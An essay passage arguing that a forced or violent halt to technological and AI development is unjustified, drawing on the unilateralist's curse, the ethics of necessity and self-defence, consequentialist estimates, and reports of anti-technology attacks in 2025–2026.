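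The unilateralist's curse, raised earlier as an objection to causing a collapse, is that a harmful act can happen because just one person able to carry it out overestimates its benefits. This can occur even if everyone with that ability wants what is best for all. Bostrom and colleagues compare it to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who has most overestimated the item's value.

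In their model, the act has a true value V, and each person's estimate is V plus a random error. Let F be the cumulative distribution of the errors, so that F(x) is the chance of an error no greater than x. If V is negative, the chance that a given person wrongly thinks the act worthwhile is

p = 1 − F(−V),

and the chance that at least one of N people does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of 50 people independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that someone acts is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 per cent. Nobody in this example is selfish or biased. People underestimate the act's value as often as they overestimate it, but the act goes ahead if even the most favourable estimate is high enough to persuade one person.

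| People able to act | Someone acts if each has a 5% chance of error | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000 | almost certain | almost certain | 63% |

Among a million people, each person's chance of error would have to be about one in 20 million to keep the chance that at least one of them errs to 5 per cent.

Real people's errors are not independent, because people who read the same books tend to make the same mistakes. This makes a mistaken act less likely than the table suggests, but it also makes agreement within a small movement poor evidence that its members are right, since fifty people who learned their views from one manifesto are not much more reliable than one person.

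Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence and reasoning, which may settle the matter. If they still disagree, each can ask how good the act would be given that everyone else who could do it has decided against it. This calls for considerable caution even in small groups. In one example, where the values of possible acts and people's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

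Most of us can't do that calculation in real life, so they also propose deferring to the group, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". People can still believe the act is right while obeying the law or accepting a majority vote. If no vote is possible, they can act only if they think a majority would approve. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest of the 50 people decide, cuts the chance of a mistaken act from 92 per cent to 5. A majority vote cuts it to practically zero if people's errors are independent.

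Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think an act is wrong may never acquire the means to do it, so a vote among only those who have the means would be skewed in its favour. They leave open whether everyone the act would affect should get a vote. In the case of a halt, it seems clear that everyone alive should, because it would affect them all.

### If a race is already on

An advocate of forcing a halt can use the same argument, because the curse also applies to inventors. If a dozen companies could each build something catastrophic, the most optimistic of them will go ahead. A lone act that stopped them would then correct a mistake and prevent a disaster.

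Bostrom and colleagues accept that where other pressures already distort a group's decisions, unilateral action can happen to push them back in the right direction. But their example of Joseph Rotblat, a conscientious and expert physicist who misjudged the race for the bomb, should worry anyone who relies on this. In 1939 Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could lead to an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

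Even if the race is real, removing one competitor does not end it. Suppose five developers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is 67 per cent. If someone forced one of them to stop and the others carried on as before, the total would fall to 59 per cent. But if the others became more secretive and hurried, and each one's risk rose to 25 per cent, the total would be 68 per cent, slightly higher than at the start. The total would be higher still if the developer who stopped had been the most careful.

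The inventors' version of the curse is a good reason for governments to take the decision away from individual companies, but it doesn't support a second group acting alone. If the company and its opponent both ignore everyone else, the likely result is what Bostrom and colleagues call a "costly tug-o-war".

The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes a more favourable view of people who act alone, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that mavericks brought about much of what we now regard as progress. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most officials with access would presumably have voted against the leak, but many people outside government might have voted for it, and it gave the public information to make its own decisions. A forced halt, by contrast, would take a decision away from the public, which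 would probably vote against halting.

Another essay, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, objects that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as a problem for every kind of agent. This is right, and Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents can avoid it. But they do so by becoming more reluctant to act, so the objection doesn't help someone who wants to justify imposing a halt unilaterally.

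### Killing, self-defence and necessity

Most people think it can be wrong to kill even when killing would do more good than harm. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients. Forcibly dismantling technological civilisation would violate this constraint on killing, because it could kill billions of people.

Many philosophers think the constraint against killing innocent people can be overridden when enough is at stake. If killing one innocent person were the only way to save everyone else, many people would think it permissible, or at least excusable. An advocate of a forced halt can argue that preventing extinction is such a case. Anyone who objects that killing is wrong therefore also needs to address when an exception applies and whether a forced halt would qualify.

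Self-defence allows people to harm an attacker, but not the patients, farmers and children who would die without industry, because they threaten nobody. It hardly covers inventors either, since most of them believe that their work is safe or useful, and any harm would depend on what many other people did later.

The principle of necessity is broader, because it sometimes allows harm to people who have done nothing wrong. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin and burn the chairs to keep warm. She is justified because she would almost certainly freeze otherwise, the danger is immediate, the fire will save her, and there is nowhere else to go. The more serious the harm to others, the more strictly these conditions apply. English law does not accept necessity as a defence to murder. In 1884, a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a dying cabin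 boy, although they might well have starved otherwise.

Suppose that technology really is going to destroy humanity. A forced halt could still fail every one of the hiker's conditions.

**Near-certainty.** This condition is about the evidence people have, which can be poor even if they turn out to be right. A man who breaks down his neighbour's door because he dreamed of a fire acts unreasonably, even if there is a fire. The arguments for near-certain catastrophe are too weak to justify killing anybody.

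Under the imminence condition, people may not use force against a danger that others still have time to deal with lawfully. A catastrophe that builds up over centuries plainly does not meet this condition. Someone who expects superintelligent AI within a few years has a better case, which would get stronger as the date approached, so the objection to imposing a halt should not rest on imminence alone.

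A forced halt most clearly fails the condition of **effectiveness**. Small-scale violence would not stop technological development, because the knowledge would survive and thousands of people elsewhere would carry on. Much greater violence might stop it, but would kill an enormous number of the people it was meant to save, and the survivors' descendants would probably rebuild industry anyway. Some philosophers defend a victim's right to resist an attacker even when she has no hope of success, but that is not a right to harm bystanders to no purpose.

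One objection to imposing a halt is that it would not be a last resort, because people who want one can still vote, publish, protest, go to court and press for treaties. They may answer that all this has failed, but governments have barely tried the more promising measures, such as tracking the chips used to train AI. If politics could not stop a technology, there would be little reason to expect a small group with far less power than governments to succeed.

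A doctor may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would probably agree, but not on a competent adult who refuses, even to save his life. Most people have not agreed to give up modern technology and would surely refuse if asked. An advocate could reply that they would agree if they understood the danger, but anyone who wants to override other people's wishes can say that. A halt is also worse than forced surgery because the people who die of it would often not be the people it saves.

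### Counting only consequences

A strict consequentialist thinks the right act is whichever has the best expected results, and so has no separate objection to killing or to acting without consent. Even by that standard, using force to prevent extinction would in practice be wrong, because its expected results are worse than those of refraining.

Suppose a violent act had a one in a million chance of causing a lasting worldwide halt to technological development, and that the halt would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 50 percentage points. The act would then reduce the risk by an average of 0.00005 points. Suppose also that the act had a 1 per cent chance of discrediting people working for a treaty, which would raise the risk by 0.1 points. That would add an average of 0.001 points, twenty times the reduction. These figures are invented, but on the same assumptions the act would reduce the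 risk overall only if its chance of causing the halt were better than one in 50,000, and that calculation leaves out the harm to its victims.

The curse makes things worse, because people who have decided that violence would help have probably overestimated its benefits.

Many consequentialists prefer to judge rules instead of single acts. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that the best set of rules would include one against acting alone in these situations. If that rule made an exception for anyone who confidently believed a catastrophe was coming, campaigners for a halt could use force against AI developers, but others could use force against the campaigners on the same grounds. Someone who believed that advanced AI would soon cure ageing, for example, could conclude that anyone delaying it was responsible for mass death.

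This verdict depends on the facts, which some readers will find unsatisfying. If one killing would certainly save humanity and nothing else would, a strict consequentialist would have to accept the killing. But nobody is in that position, and anyone who feels sure they are has good reason to suspect a mistake.

### Does belief in doom commit anyone to violence?

Some critics say that people who expect technology to destroy humanity must either endorse violence or admit that they don't really believe what they say. They reason that if extinction is almost certain, anything that might prevent or delay it is worth doing.

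The size of a danger does not show that a particular response would reduce it. A doctor who is certain that her patient will die without treatment still has no reason to give him a drug that does not work, and she has a strong reason not to give him one that will make him worse. The more certain someone is that catastrophe will happen whatever people do, the less they can expect any one act, including an act of violence, to prevent it.

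People can sincerely believe that the world is in great danger and still hold back from violence because they think murder is wrong. In the 1980s, millions of people thought nuclear war was a serious possibility, and they marched, voted and wrote to their representatives. People can also doubt their own judgement. Some environmentalists were right that the environment was in danger, but they campaigned against nuclear power for decades and may have made climate change worse.

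Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, has argued for an international ban that governments would enforce by military action if necessary, and has rejected violence by individuals. These positions are no more inconsistent than wanting police to enforce the law while opposing vigilantes, though critics sometimes see a contradiction. A government's use of force can still be reckless or unjust. Attacking a nuclear-armed country that had never signed the treaty could start the catastrophe the attack was meant to prevent, so it would have to meet the same conditions of necessity as any other use of force.

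Belief in doom might make some people more likely to commit violence, even though it does not logically lead to it. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, quotes a study that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. This association doesn't show that the fear causes the support, and very few people who tell a survey that violence can be justified ever commit any. Fear of extinction is also only one of many fears about technology.

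AI enthusiasts may contribute to extremism too. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that describing AI as both inevitable and disruptive can create desperation. This seems plausible, because someone who thinks lawful opposition is pointless has lost one of the main reasons to stick to it. People who warn of catastrophe can make violence less likely by saying clearly that it would be wrong and useless, and by explaining what else their audience can do.

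### The violence of 2025 and 2026

Nobody knows exactly how much anti-technology violence there is. Lubrano notes that there is no comprehensive database, and that existing ones often class such attacks as anarchist, environmentalist or far-right. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counted 74 attacks and foiled plots in the United States in 2025 by extremists, people radicalised online and people with grievances of every kind. The attacks killed 50 people. Anti-technology violence was probably a small part of this total.

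Lubrano describes a run of incidents between November 2025 and April 2026. Anarchist groups in France, Germany and Italy claimed responsibility for arson and sabotage. One attack in Berlin in January cut off electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. In early April, Italian police arrested a 26-year-old man in Rome for allegedly preparing acts of terrorism inspired by Kaczynski. A few days later, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. On 10 April, a man attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, without injuring him. Lubrano reports no deaths. He finds some coordination but no single campaign, and most of those responsible seem to have acted alone or in small groups.

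Their motives varied. The anarchists mentioned surveillance, war and damage to the environment. The man arrested in Rome wanted a return to pre-industrial life. The suspect in the attack on Altman's home is the only one in this series who reportedly feared that AI would destroy humanity. According to the Miami Herald, investigators found writings in which he warned of "our impending extinction". CTC Sentinel's *Beyond Misuse* discussed the two American cases in April 2026, when no court had yet established the allegations, and suggested that opposition to AI might be producing grievances that do not fit familiar ideologies.

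GNET distinguishes extremists who aim only to destroy technology, or one type of it, from members of other movements who use hostility to technology to serve a different cause. Only the first group could be acting on the argument for a halt, and most of them have other reasons, so the argument explains little of the violence so far. That could change if more people came to expect extinction from AI. McCabe (2026) considers this possibility in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* by examining past anti-AI violence and how new terrorist causes have emerged.

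Violence of some kind continued after the spring. In September, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that protesters had vandalised a laboratory and left graffiti calling for further destruction. The same month, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats against local officials in the United States and arrests of residents at public meetings. A threat against an official is a crime meant to frighten, whereas police may arrest someone at a meeting just for refusing to sit down.

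The great majority of people who oppose AI or data centres do so peacefully. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, attributes much of the opposition to data centres to their social and environmental harms, not to extremism. People who object to a noisy data centre near their home need not have any view about the future of civilisation. Even those who want to dismantle industrial society can work towards that lawfully.

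There is no sign that the attacks have slowed technological development. They have frightened people, cut off strangers' electricity and drawn the attention of the security services. SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Backlash Grows* (2026), citing documents obtained by Wired, reported in June that American agencies were tracking "anti-tech extremism" as an emerging threat. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported in September that an AI company was also taking an interest in its opponents. It is hard to tell how much of this scrutiny the violence caused. *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026) describes pressure on lawful critics for another reason, the Trump administration's belief that China was behind the opposition to data centres.

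Lubrano warns that treating ordinary critics of technology as a security threat would support the extremists' claim that technology is used to control people, and could drive more critics to violence. He recommends protecting likely victims, pursuing attackers, and giving people harmed by technology a real say in how it develops. Advocates of a lawful halt have a particular interest in this approach, because each attack puts at risk their freedom to organise and the trust of people who do not yet agree with them, and they need both.
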